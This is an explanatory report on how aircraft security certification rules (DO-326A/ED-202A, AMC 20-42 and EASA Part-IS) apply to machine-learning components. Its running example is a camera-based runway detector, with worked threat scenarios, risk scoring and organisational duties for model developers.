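# Airworthiness security rules DO-326A, ED-202A and EASA Part-IS applied to machine learning

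## Aircraft security rules and learned components

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with deliberate electronic attack. Before an airline can fly a new model of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which a regulator grants after reviewing evidence that the design is safe. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both now also want evidence that nobody can endanger the aircraft by interfering with its computers.

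The security rules developed around conventional software, in which programmers specify what the system does. Manufacturers and researchers are now working on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An attacker can manipulate such a component by altering its training data or the scene in front of its camera, as well as its files. People in the industry disagree about how far the existing rules cover these attacks.

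### Why attack needed its own rules

Ordinary safety certification deals with parts that break and people who make mistakes. Engineers classify each possible failure by the severity of its effect, from none to catastrophic, and more severe effects require more rigorous development. The development assurance level (DAL) grades that rigour from A, the most critical, to E. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Its processes are meant to minimise the errors people make while designing, writing and checking software, as the Aerospace Industries Association explained in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024).

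Safety analysis based on measurable failure rates and independent failures doesn't work for deliberate attacks. Engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump fails, and two pumps on separate circuits rarely fail at the same time. But someone who has found a flaw in a flight computer's software can trigger it at the worst moment, and in every computer that runs the same code. Analysts can't assign a failure rate to such an attack, although they can estimate how difficult it would be. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), the agency's main guidance on the subject, therefore bases risk on both the severity of the outcome and the difficulty of the attack.

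Aircraft had also become easier for attackers to reach. The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) lists possible entry points, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, software that crews load in the field, airport gate networks, satellite links, pilots' tablets and GPS data. The agency had found its existing airworthiness rules, including its general rule on system failures, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the resulting vulnerabilities. EASA reasoned similarly, and FlightGlobal reported that it considered all recently designed large aircraft potentially sensitive to such threats because their avionics are interconnected.

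The rules' term for a deliberate electronic attack is intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). The FAA takes its definition from a glossary by RTCA, a US standards body. An IUEI is a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action involving unauthorized access to, or use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of, information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. The FAA also leaves cases of people cutting wires or contaminating fuel to other agencies.

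### Three layers of rules

Some rules govern aircraft design, standards describe how to show compliance, and other rules govern the organisations that design, build and operate aircraft.

For large aeroplanes in Europe, the design requirement is CS 25.1319, published in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25*. An applicant for a certificate must protect equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs) that may make the aeroplane less safe. The applicant must consider each system separately and in relation to the others, and show that the security risks have been identified, assessed and "mitigated as necessary", which leaves the choice of protection to the applicant. The applicant must also supply procedures for maintaining the protections in service.

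CS 25.1319 covers only security threats that could affect the safety of the aeroplane. EASA gives the example of a device that processes passengers' credit cards. An airline may have good reason to secure it, but EASA does not review it for certification because a breach would not endanger the flight. Likewise, an attack on a learned component falls under CS 25.1319 only if the component's wrong output can affect the aeroplane's safety.

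The wording came from a working group that the FAA commissioned in December 2014 and that included EASA representatives. In August 2016 the group submitted unanimous recommendations, including a draft requirement. EASA adopted the draft wording directly in July 2020, along with provisions for engines, propellers, small aeroplanes and rotorcraft. According to *EASA Updates CS 23 to Strengthen Cybersecurity Compliance for Small Aeroplanes* (Papageorgiou, 2026), EASA has since accepted a lighter standard, ASTM F3532-25, for small aeroplanes.

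In the United States, the FAA achieves a similar result through special conditions, which set requirements for one aircraft design where the general rules do not address a novel feature. It first used them for security on the Boeing 787 and has since applied them to every new large-aeroplane project and to relevant design changes. The June bulletin of ARSA (2026), the association of US repair stations, lists a recent set for Boeing 757-200s that Honeywell is modifying. The new digital architecture opens previously isolated electronics to external networks. In August 2024 the FAA proposed a general rule that would replace most special conditions of this kind, but as of 1 June 2026 it had not sent a final version for White House approval, according to the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

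CS 25.1319 is less than a page long and gives no method for compliance, so EASA points applicants to AMC 20-42. An AMC (acceptable means of compliance) is EASA's non-binding statement of one way to satisfy a rule. Applicants may propose another way, subject to EASA's acceptance. AMC 20-42 relies on standards that RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish jointly as equivalent texts with separate numbers. DO-326/ED-202 sets out the process, meaning the activities an applicant carries out and the evidence it produces. DO-356/ED-203 supplies methods for those activities, and DO-355/ED-204 covers keeping an aircraft secure in service.

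Part-IS is the European rule for organisations such as companies and airports, not aircraft. It is set out in two regulations, (EU) 2022/1645 and (EU) 2023/203, whose official titles appear in EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/014/R* (2025). Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airports, while 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance firms and training organisations, among others. Each organisation must manage the information security risks in its own work that could affect aviation safety. Part-IS is unusually important for machine learning because much of what determines a learned component's behaviour happens on a company's servers before any aircraft is involved.

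### Which edition applies

EASA's guidance does not yet reflect the latest revision of the process standard. EUROCAE published ED-202B on 17 October 2024, according to an announcement on EASA's website (Goebel, *New Publication*, 2024). It replaced ED-202A of June 2014. The public summary of EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024) lists improved discussions of the security process and change impact analysis, and a new questionnaire for judging the impact of a change. Applicants use change impact analysis to work out how a modification affects the security case, so the revision is relevant to any model that its developer later retrains. EUROCAE sells the full text, at 205 euros for non-members, so public discussion of the standards relies heavily on summaries and regulators' accounts.

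| Standard | Subject | Edition listed in AMC 20-42 | Newer edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326 / ED-202 | Process | A (2014) | B (October 2024) |
| DO-356 / ED-203 | Methods | A (June 2018) | None as of July 2026 |
| DO-355 / ED-204 | Security in service | Original (June 2014) | A; revision B in preparation in September 2025 |

In September 2025, EASA's representative told the standards committee that EASA was updating AMC 20-42 to take in ED-202B but had no release date, according to minutes published by RTCA (2025). In April 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *AMC-20 General Acceptable Means of Compliance for Airworthiness of Products*, the collection that includes AMC 20-42, was still a January 2022 amendment on lightning, radiated fields and multi-core processors. On 30 July 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou,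 2026) again described the A edition as the recognised one. EASA's online text of AMC 20-42 still named ED-202A and DO-326A in mid-August 2026.

That July post lists ED-204A/DO-355A as the recognised standard for security in service, but AMC 20-42 lists the original edition.

In practice, the two generations are already used together. EUROCAE's *ER-042* (2026), a collection of answers to industry questions, covers using the B edition of the process standard with the A edition of the methods standard. Its answers do not affect compliance. Under AMC 20-42, an applicant in Europe who prefers ED-202B can ask EASA to accept it as an alternative means of compliance.

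### How a learned component is made

The running example is a runway detector. A camera in the nose of an airliner films the view ahead during the landing approach, and a neural network locates the runway's four corners in each frame. Conventional software then combines the corner positions with the runway's known dimensions and the camera's mounting angle to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and sends the result to the pilots' display or the autopilot. The design is generic, but *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists vision-based landing among the uses of neural networks in aviation.

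Small errors in locating the runway corners in the image can matter. If the camera spreads a 40-degree field of view over 4,000 pixels, each pixel spans about a hundredth of a degree. If the network then places all four corners 20 pixels too far left, the bearing to the runway is wrong by 0.2 degrees. At 3 kilometres, that is a sideways error of about 10 metres, on a runway that may be 45 metres wide.

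To build the detector, the developer first gathers many thousands of images of approaches, from flights or simulators, at different airports and in different light and weather. People or software then mark the true corner positions in each image, and these marks are the labels.

Training comes next. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, most of which are called weights. Write *f(x; θ)* for the network's output on image *x* with parameters *θ*, and *y* for the correct label. A loss function *L* measures how far the output lies from the label. The training program adjusts *θ* step by step to shrink the average loss over the *N* training images:

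(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and nobody chooses them individually. They end up encoding whatever regularities in the images help reduce the loss, including ones the developer never noticed.

The developer then tests the network on images kept out of training and, if the results are good enough, freezes the parameters. Programmers turn the frozen network into code for the aircraft's computer, where it only computes outputs from new images, a phase called inference. Some systems keep adjusting their parameters during operation. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude these systems from their analysis because they add so much complexity. The runway detector here is also frozen.

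A network fits poorly with DO-178C, whether or not it is frozen. The standard requires a developer to trace source code back to written requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible for weights, since no one can match particular values to particular functions. DO-178C also requires the developer to measure how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, this reveals untested branches. A network's code has hardly any branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single random input exercised all of it. The measurement does not cover the weights, which determine the network's behaviour. Treating the weights as a configuration file does not help, because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

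Three kinds of attack target a model at different stages of its life. In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from, before or during training, so that the trained model misbehaves. For instance, the attacker might shift the marked corners in a fraction of the runway images. In model tampering, an attacker alters or replaces a trained model's parameters or files. This can happen at any time after training, whether on the developer's servers, on the way to the airline or aboard the aircraft. An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered or staged so that a learned component gives a wrong output. It affects an intact model during inference, for example through a pattern on the ground that the camera films during the approach.

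The Aerospace Industries Association names other threats, including extracting a deployed model to reverse-engineer it and creating conditions in which the system never calls the model.

### How far learned components have come

Efforts to certify learned components have begun with functions whose failure would do little harm. Dmitriev and colleagues argued in 2022 that a frozen network could meet every applicable objective of DO-178C at DAL D, the level for software whose failure has only minor effects. Their argument works because the objectives that a network cannot meet, such as tracing its detailed design, do not apply at that level. It would not apply to a runway detector that steers an automatic landing, where a failure could be catastrophic. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the FAA's draft roadmap would also limit machine learning to low-risk applications at first.

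For anything more critical, the industry has been waiting for a dedicated standard from a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based engineering society. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the committee's work covered unintentional errors but not attacks.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that developers had publicly demonstrated some AI cockpit systems in Cologne by September 2026, and that EASA was moving toward requirements specific to each domain of aviation. A demonstration does not require a type certificate, so it is weak evidence about what certified aircraft carry.

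## How the airworthiness security process works

A manufacturer that follows DO-326/ED-202 analyses attacks alongside its ordinary design and safety work. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (DO-326A, 2014) adds security objectives and data requirements to the existing guidance in ARP4754A for aircraft systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. RTCA wrote it for airliners with more than 19 passenger seats. It does not cover airport or airline security, or services such as GPS that national agencies manage.

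RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), the A edition of DO-356/ED-203, is 370 pages long, compared with 88 for the process standard. The methods standard assumes the applicant already has a comprehensive flight safety programme.

### Planning and scope

The applicant begins with a security certification plan, which shows how it will carry out each activity. According to LDRA, which sells software testing tools, an appendix to the process standard gives the purpose, inputs, outputs and compliance objectives of each plan. Planning requirements vary with the severity of the possible effects, and the applicant must agree some plans with the authority case by case.

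The applicant next defines the security scope, starting with a list of assets, which are the equipment, functions and data that could endanger the aircraft if attacked. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems recommends starting with the whole aircraft, including its external communications and the people off board who interact with it, and then working down to subsystems, interfaces and file transfers. The applicant also identifies the security perimeter, which is the set of interfaces through which an attack could reach the assets. Everything outside the perimeter is the security environment, where the applicant has to rely on assumptions, such as how an airline controls its maintenance laptops.

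Italy's military airworthiness authority gives the fullest public account of this step. *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (Ministero della Difesa, 2020), which draws on DO-326A, requires analysts to consider every interface, but they may leave one out of the detailed assessment if they can justify it. If the assessment excludes physical and personnel security, analysts must treat the system's users as possible participants in an attack.

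For the runway detector, the assets would include the computer that runs the neural network, the file of trained parameters, the camera link and the position data sent to the autopilot. The perimeter would certainly include the port mechanics use to load new software. People disagree about whether it should also include the scene in front of the camera.

### Preliminary and final risk assessments

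The applicant assesses security risk during design and again once it can test the result. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God) describes a preliminary assessment of the whole aircraft followed by preliminary assessments of individual systems. In the safety process, engineers likewise allocate DALs at aircraft level and then pass them down to the systems, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026).

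EASA sets out the security assessment as a loop. The applicant identifies the environment, the assets and the paths an attacker could take. The applicant then works out the safety consequences of an attack on each asset and judges how much threat remains given the existing protections. If the resulting risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protections, evaluates how well they work and assesses the risk again. The loop ends only when every remaining (residual) risk is acceptable.

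Each added protection, called a security measure, may be technical, such as a filter between two networks, or procedural, such as a rule about who may load software. The applicant writes security requirements for the technical measures, gives them to the hardware and software teams, and defines a security architecture that shows which parts of the system implement each measure. The Ministero della Difesa recommends a layered design, with flight-critical computers in the innermost layer, equipment with outside connections in the outermost, and separate data buses for each. Where a link between layers is unavoidable, the designers should monitor its traffic and be able to disconnect equipment that behaves abnormally.

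The final assessment checks whether the finished measures reduce the risk as the preliminary assessment assumed. Analysts now work from the bottom up, starting with the components as built, whereas during design they worked from dangerous outcomes down to the components that could cause them. A weakness found at this stage can lead to new requirements and another round of design.

### Verification and evidence

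EASA expects the applicant to verify its security measures through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness testing, in which testers feed a system abnormal inputs. "When necessary", the applicant must also test from the perspective of a potential adversary.

The applicant has to give the authority evidence that connects all this work. A reviewer should be able to start from a dangerous outcome, find the attacks that could cause it, identify the measures that counter those attacks and check the test results for each measure. The applicant also has to justify accepting the remaining risks and explain how they will stay acceptable.

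The last part is a set of instructions for the airline, which can cover physical security, auditing and managing cryptographic keys. Once the aircraft is in service, operators report security occurrences to the designer. The designer must consider whether an attack caused any reported occurrence and must assess threats that nobody foresaw at certification. A modified aircraft requires a change impact analysis.

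### Threat conditions and threat scenarios

A threat condition is the effect of an attack on the aircraft or the people in it. Analysts grade threat conditions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, the same severity scale they already use for failures. The scale works for both because the consequences are the same. Merks, Troczyński and Delay concluded in *Impact of Security Measures on Safety* (2024), a study for EASA, that an attack and an accidental hazard both end in a failure condition and differ only in intent.

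Alex Lomas of the security testing firm Pen Test Partners writes in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (2025) that only systems with threat conditions of at least major severity have to go through ED-203A. A major condition reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload.

A threat scenario is a path from an attacker through an entry point to a threat condition. Its main elements, according to Blecken and colleagues, are an origin, vulnerabilities, attack paths, any security measures and the resulting threat conditions. One threat condition usually has several scenarios, because an attacker may be able to reach the same computer by satellite link, laptop or USB stick.

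Analysts can organise the scenarios as a tree, with the threat condition at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, joined by "and" where an attacker needs all of them and by "or" where any one is enough. From the tree, analysts derive cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can produce the threat condition. According to the Ministero della Difesa, DO-356 introduced this technique as threat tree analysis, an adaptation of the fault trees that safety engineers use. The ministry adds its own requirement that no single vulnerability in a military aircraft may lead to a catastrophic event.

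### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Severity is one half of the risk. For the other half, the difficulty of the attack, ED-203A uses a score. Lomas names three factors:

- Preparation means: whether public information is enough or the attacker needs inside knowledge.
- Window of opportunity: whether the attack can happen at any time or only in certain phases of flight.
- Execution means: whether the attacker needs expertise and purpose-built tools.

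Analysts use these factors to derive an effective level of protection between 0 (none) and 30 (very high). They must do this for every route through the system, including those where an attacker takes over one device and uses it to reach the next.

A table then combines the severity of the threat condition with the level of threat and shows whether the risk is acceptable. RTCA and EUROCAE include their table in the standard they sell, and neither EASA's guidance nor Lomas's account reproduces it. *Cyber Security Risk Assessment for the Continuing Airworthiness* (Klim and Skorek, 2019) describes the general form as a matrix of likelihood and severity. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the kind of aircraft. EASA notes that a threat condition with a major effect may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

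The Ministero della Difesa did publish a method in full, though it is the ministry's own and not the one in DO-356A. Analysts score the attacker on attributes such as experience and knowledge of the system, divide each score by the maximum for that attribute, and add up the results. They score the system's exposure in the same way, then read the likelihood from this table:

| Exposure of the system | Very low attacker capability | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
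|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Remote | Occasional | Likely |
| Low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Remote | Occasional | Likely |
| Medium | Remote | Remote | Occasional | Likely | Frequent |
| High | Occasional | Occasional | Likely | Frequent | Frequent |
| Very high | Likely | Likely | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |

The ministry treats the attacker's capability as fixed, so a designer can lower the likelihood only by reducing exposure. Against a highly capable attacker, reducing exposure never brings the likelihood below "occasional". In the ministry's example, a hazardous threat condition with an occasional likelihood still calls for more rigorous development. The choice of attacker can therefore determine the result before anyone examines the design.

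### Security assurance levels

A security measure that an applicant relies on in its risk assessment, such as a firewall, may itself contain mistakes. The applicant therefore assigns each measure a security assurance level (SAL) from 0 to 3, which sets how rigorously the applicant must develop and check it, with 3 the most demanding.

SALs resemble DALs, and people confuse them, but they apply to different things:

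| | DAL | SAL |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Development of a function or item | Development of a security measure |
| Scale | A (highest) to E | 3 (highest) to 0 |
| Where it comes from | Safety assessment | Security risk assessment |
| What it demands | For software, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A | A share of ED-203A's 39 security assurance objectives |

The software figures come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Testing requirements also become stricter as the level rises. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

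None of the DO-178C objectives deals with security, according to Blecken and colleagues. A developer could meet all 71 objectives for DAL A without anyone trying to break into the software. ED-203A does set security objectives. Some extend work that software teams already do, such as writing requirements, designing and verifying. A team can meet these partly through its DO-178C work if it accounts for deliberate attacks. Others, including searching for vulnerabilities and monitoring security in service, have no counterpart in DO-178C. Of ED-203A's 39 objectives, 32 apply to individual software or hardware items as well as to other levels.

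The two grades can also differ within one aircraft. The Ministero della Difesa compares a flight control computer at DAL A with a communications computer at DAL C. The flight control computer is well isolated, so its security assessment raises no concern. The communications computer is exposed to attack, so the ministry raises its security grade to B and then its DAL to match. The ministry uses an older scheme from DO-326A, which grades security assurance from A to E by the severity of the effect, while ED-203A uses a separate scale from 0 to 3.

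The committee argued over what each SAL should require until late in the drafting of DO-356A. In RTCA's *SC 216 Sept 2017 summary* (2017), a Thales representative objected that the SAL 2 objectives seemed to apply only to dedicated security functions. The company also wanted to be able to address strengthening interfaces in older software. Another participant called for re-examining the levels, starting from the hazard. RTCA published the standard nine months later.

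Under EASA's guidance, a supplier can build security measures with assigned SALs into equipment that is certified separately from any aircraft, and the aircraft designer can take credit for them. But according to RTCA's minutes of December 2025, EASA acknowledged at a committee meeting that this credit is hard to obtain because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. A company that sells runway detectors to several manufacturers therefore could not complete the security case alone.

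### Refutation

In refutation, testers use testing and analysis to try to show that a system can be attacked. They act as attackers and start from the attack scenarios in the risk assessment, whereas ordinary verification starts from a requirement and checks that the system meets it. They look for vulnerabilities that the earlier analysis missed and challenge its assessment of the known ones.

A network filter might be required to block messages from the passenger cabin. A verification test sends such messages and confirms that the filter blocks them. Refutation testers might send messages so malformed that the filter crashes, then check whether it lets traffic through while it restarts. If no requirement covers restarting, the filter could pass ordinary verification without being tested for that weakness.

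Blecken and colleagues point out that no DO-178C activity covers refutation, so software teams have to add it to their normal process. Refutation also needs different people, and Blecken and colleagues expect security experts to do most of the work.

### Malicious code in the runway detector's computer

Suppose the runway detector runs on a landing computer that can guide an automatic landing in fog. The landing computer gets new software and network parameters from an onboard maintenance server, and mechanics connect laptops to that server. All the design details, scores and thresholds here are illustrative.

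The analysts identify two threat conditions. In the first, the landing computer sends the autopilot a wrong but plausible position, and neither the crew nor any other system detects the error. The edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is 22.5 metres from the centreline, so a sideways error of 25 metres at touchdown would put the aircraft on the grass, and the analysts rate this condition catastrophic. In the second, the landing computer stops sending positions and warns the crew, who abandon the approach. The analysts rate this condition major because it adds to the crew's workload and reduces the safety margin.

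They then build a threat scenario in which a criminal infects a mechanic's laptop. When the mechanic connects it, malicious code moves to the maintenance server and from there, disguised as an update, to the landing computer. The code changes the calculated position just before the computer sends it to the autopilot, without altering the neural network. Two vulnerabilities make this possible: the server accepts files from any laptop, and the landing computer installs whatever the server sends. The only existing protection is that the airline scans laptops for malware.

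To rate the scenario, the analysts give each of the three factors up to 10 points and add up the points. The acceptability table in this example requires at least 12 points for a major threat condition, 18 for a hazardous one and 24 for a catastrophic one.

| Protections in place | Preparation | Window | Execution | Total | Acceptable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop scanning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Neither condition |
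| Scanning and a network filter | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 | Loss of position only |
| Scanning, filter and signature check | 8 | 7 | 9 | 24 | Both conditions |

The first row fails for both conditions. The applicant adds a filter that passes files from the maintenance server to the landing computer only while the aircraft is parked and a mechanic has switched on a loading mode. This narrows the attacker's window of opportunity. The score of 16 is enough for the loss of position but not for the undetected wrong position, although the attack path is the same.

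The applicant therefore repeats the process and adds a signature check. The supplier signs each update with a secret cryptographic key, and the landing computer rejects any file without a valid signature. An attacker now has to defeat the check or steal the key. The total reaches 24, which just meets the threshold for a catastrophic condition.

The threat tree shows what the attacker still needs. Let *L* stand for control of a laptop, *F* for getting past the filter (by breaking it or by waiting for a loading session), *S* for defeating the signature check and *K* for stealing the key. The threat condition *T* then requires:

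*T* = *L* and *F* and (*S* or *K*)

The cut sets are {*L*, *F*, *S*} and {*L*, *F*, *K*}. Each has three events, so the design appears to satisfy a rule against single vulnerabilities, but this holds only if the events are independent. If the filter and the signature check use the same software library to read files, one flaw in the library could defeat both.

The applicant assigns SAL 3 to the signature check and SAL 2 to the filter. The landing computer is already at DAL A because its accidental failure could be catastrophic. The filter would get a much lower DAL on safety grounds, since a broken filter that blocks everything only delays an update. The filter's SAL instead reflects what could happen if an attacker got through.

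Verification engineers test the landing computer against the written requirements. They give it valid, altered, unsigned, damaged and oversized files and confirm that it installs only the valid ones. Refutation testers start with an infected laptop and try to get any code to run on the landing computer. If they discover the shared library, the score of 24 is no longer valid, and the applicant has to change the design and repeat the assessment.

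Some risk remains because a thief with the supplier's key could sign malicious code, and the landing computer would accept it. The applicant has to rate that attack path separately and state how the supplier and the airline must protect the keys. The signature also proves only who approved a file, so a badly trained network with a valid signature would pass the check.

### Steps that assume written behaviour

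The process handles this attack well, and the neural network barely changes the process. The parameter file needs the same protection as any other file. Every security measure is conventional software with requirements that a tester can check, and several steps in the process depend on this.

| Step | Assumes behaviour written in requirements and code? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security scope | No | The applicant lists equipment, data and connections |
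| Threat conditions and severity | No | Analysts describe effects on the aircraft, whatever the cause |
| Threat scenarios | Partly | Analysts look for flaws in a design or its code, but a network's weaknesses may lie in its weights |
| Threat rating | Partly | The score depends on protections behaving as specified |
| Security requirements and architecture | Yes | Each technical measure needs a written statement of what it must do |
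| Software development | Yes | Developers trace code to requirements |
| Security verification | Yes | Engineers derive tests from requirements and need to know which inputs count as abnormal |
| Refutation | No | Testers start from attacks |

The dependence is strongest in software development. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes traceability between requirements and source code as one of DO-178C's proxies for safety, reliability and predictability. This proxy works for the signature check, whose function can be stated in one sentence, but not for a neural network's weights.

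The marked steps would matter in the example if the attacker targeted the network itself, or if the applicant used a learned component as a security measure. If the applicant replaced the signature check with a neural network trained to recognise malicious files, the tracing problem would affect a protection that the risk rating depends on. The "no" for refutation means only that testers can begin without requirements. It is harder to determine whether their search can support a high SAL for a network.

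### ER-042 and the next edition

EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (ER-042, 2026) is a companion report that clarifies the A edition of the methods standard. RTCA publishes an identical text as RR-003. Three chapters answer questions from industry in no more than two pages each, and a fourth contains longer papers on sections that need more explanation. EUROCAE sells the report for 110 euros, and its public description does not list the questions.

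According to the minutes of December 2025, the committee had just added a section on SALs and DALs to the draft, based on the FAA's latest guidance. Members also wanted to explain how to treat previously certified systems and set up a group to write that section by March. They had removed a section on commercial off-the-shelf parts, even though EASA considered guidance on such parts critical because applicants' approaches varied so much.

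The report adds no requirements, which limits its use to regulators. In RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (September 2025), the FAA explained that it needs consensus standards for its advisory circulars and that reports "will not work". Any change to the methods the FAA recognises therefore has to wait for DO-356B/ED-203B.

The new edition was first planned as a "change" to ED-203A. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security*, a web page on the committee's work, listed the change with a target date of 30 September 2025. By that month the committee had turned it into a full revision. A participant at the September meeting suggested adding an appendix on refutation testing, but the committee's co-chair from Boeing was not ready to extend its remit.

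RTCA's *December 2025 PMC Report* (2025) links the revision, DO-356B, to the FAA's Advisory Circular 20-200X, the guidance that is to accompany the agency's proposed cybersecurity rule. Under the plan discussed in December, formal development of DO-356B would start only after the companion report came out. The agenda that RTCA (2026) issued for a June meeting in Cologne still listed the two documents together as the work of one subgroup. EUROCAE announced the report on 28 July 2026.

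In December, EASA also told the committee that its pending proposal on AI did not cover cybersecurity. The agency was considering how to adapt security work for machine learning, particularly the activities developers would carry out on their data sets.

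## What Part-IS asks of organisations that build and use models

Part-IS already applies to the data and servers that aviation organisations use to train models, wherever an attack on them could affect safety. The rule does not mention machine learning, so its effect on developers depends on how people interpret general terms such as "data" and "services".

### Who has to comply, and from when

The European Commission can make rules for airworthiness and airports by a simpler procedure than it uses for its other aviation rules, so it put Part-IS into two acts, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* (2022) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023). According to EASA's Q&A collection *Information Security (Part-IS)*, the Commission meant to issue them together, but the second came out late.

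| | Regulation 2022/1645 | Regulation 2023/203 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 16 October 2025 | 22 February 2026 |
| Organisations | Approved design and production organisations, airport operators, apron management and ground handling firms | Air operators, maintenance and continuing airworthiness firms, pilot and controller training organisations, simulator operators, aeromedical centres, providers of air navigation and drone traffic services |
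| Main exemptions | Design and production organisations that work only on ELA2 aircraft, a category of light aircraft | Firms that deal only with certain light aircraft, air navigation providers with a limited certificate, flight information providers that only declare their activities |
| Numbered duties | IS.D.OR.200 to 260 | IS.I.OR.200 to 260 |

Ground handling firms were not in the original text. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/22* (2025) added them.

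An organisation can also ask its authority for a derogation under point 200(e). It must show through a documented risk assessment that nothing it does poses an information security risk to aviation safety. EASA gives the example of a company that makes only carpets or interiors, and contrasts this with work on aircraft software, navigation or avionics. The developer of a runway detector is therefore unlikely to get a derogation.

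Some companies that train models for aircraft fall outside Part-IS, because it applies only to organisations with particular aviation approvals or declarations. A start-up that sells trained networks to an avionics manufacturer may have neither. Part-IS also does not cover design organisations that only declare their activities to EASA. Companies outside the rule have to follow its practices only if a customer writes them into a contract.

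Many companies already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. The standard covers most of what Part-IS requires, but EASA gives credit for the certificate only if the company has also included aviation safety in its risk management.

### The developer's risk assessment

Suppose a company with an EASA design approval develops the runway detector. It films landing approaches, pays a contractor to mark the runway corners in the footage, trains the network on rented cloud servers and delivers the parameter file to an aircraft manufacturer.

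Point IS.D.OR.200 requires the company to run an information security management system (ISMS), a documented way of finding, treating and reporting information security risks. Under point 240, the head of the design organisation must have the authority to fund the system. Point 250 requires a manual describing it, and the competent authority must approve the first edition. The duties in Regulation 2023/203 are nearly identical and use the same numbering.

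The company can scale its ISMS to the nature and complexity of its work. EASA revised its advice on this in July 2025, in *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025). According to EASA's page about the decision, it amended only the guidance material, which explains the rule and is non-binding. Under the guidance, an organisation should mainly consider the risks it may pose to others, along with its own exposure. It should take account of its position in the chain of organisations, and of the complexity of its structure and of its computer systems and data, including their connections to outside parties. A developer with 30 employees would have a simple structure, but it would need a more elaborate ISMS than its size suggests if its neural network guides automatic landings and it trains that network on someone else's servers.

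Point 205 covers the risk assessment. The company must identify its activities, facilities, resources and services, including services it receives. It must also identify the "equipment, systems, data and information" that contribute to them. For the runway detector, the inventory would include:

- the runway images and their labels
- the instructions given to the people who label them
- the training program and its settings
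- the cloud account, with its access keys
- the images kept back for testing
- each saved version of the network's parameters

Developers sometimes start from a network that someone else trained on general photographs, then train it further on their own images. Point 205 is a better guide here than the regulation's opening article, because the network contributes to the company's design work whatever its origin. The opening article refers to data "used for civil aviation purposes", which doesn't obviously describe a collection of holiday photographs.

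The assessment must also include attacks that involve no hacking. EASA explains that the rule uses "information security" instead of "cybersecurity" so that it covers threats outside computer networks. A labeller bribed to mark runway corners in the wrong place would be such a threat.

The company then gives each risk a level on a scale it chooses, based on the potential for the threat scenario to occur and the severity of its safety consequences. The EASA guidance describes an exchange between safety and security specialists. Safety engineers describe the system and its hazards, and set a target likelihood for a successful attack that matches the severity of the consequences. Security analysts report the likelihood their security measures achieve and any new hazards those measures create. The two groups repeat this until the likelihood meets the target.

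Applying this to training data is difficult. To rate an attack on the labels, analysts have to estimate how likely someone is to change them, and whether the change would survive training and make the detector misplace a runway. The second estimate depends on how a network learns, and a company's security staff may have no basis for it. Under the guidance, safety engineers are asked to specify how much uncertainty they can accept, so a company can't just enter a low estimate.

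Point 205(d) requires the company to revise the assessment when there is a change in the elements it covers, the company's interfaces with other organisations, or the company's knowledge of the risks. Adding 5,000 images from a new supplier would trigger a review, and so would published research on a new way to corrupt the same kind of network.

### Treating the risks

Under point 210, the company must develop measures against every risk it finds unacceptable, put them in place in good time and check that they keep working. The measures must let it control the circumstances that allow an attack, reduce the consequences for safety or avoid the risk. They must not create new unacceptable risks. EASA points out that insurance does not count as treatment, because it pays for the consequences without controlling them.

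The amended EASA guidance calls for measures that cover the whole life of each asset, including configuration management, the supply chain and contracted services. This suits training data well, because someone could alter an image at each stage as it passes through a camera, an upload, a labeller's screen, a storage folder and several rounds of training. The company might record a cryptographic fingerprint of every image and label when it accepts them, so that it can detect later changes. It might also put different employees in charge of the training images and the test images, so that no single person could alter both.

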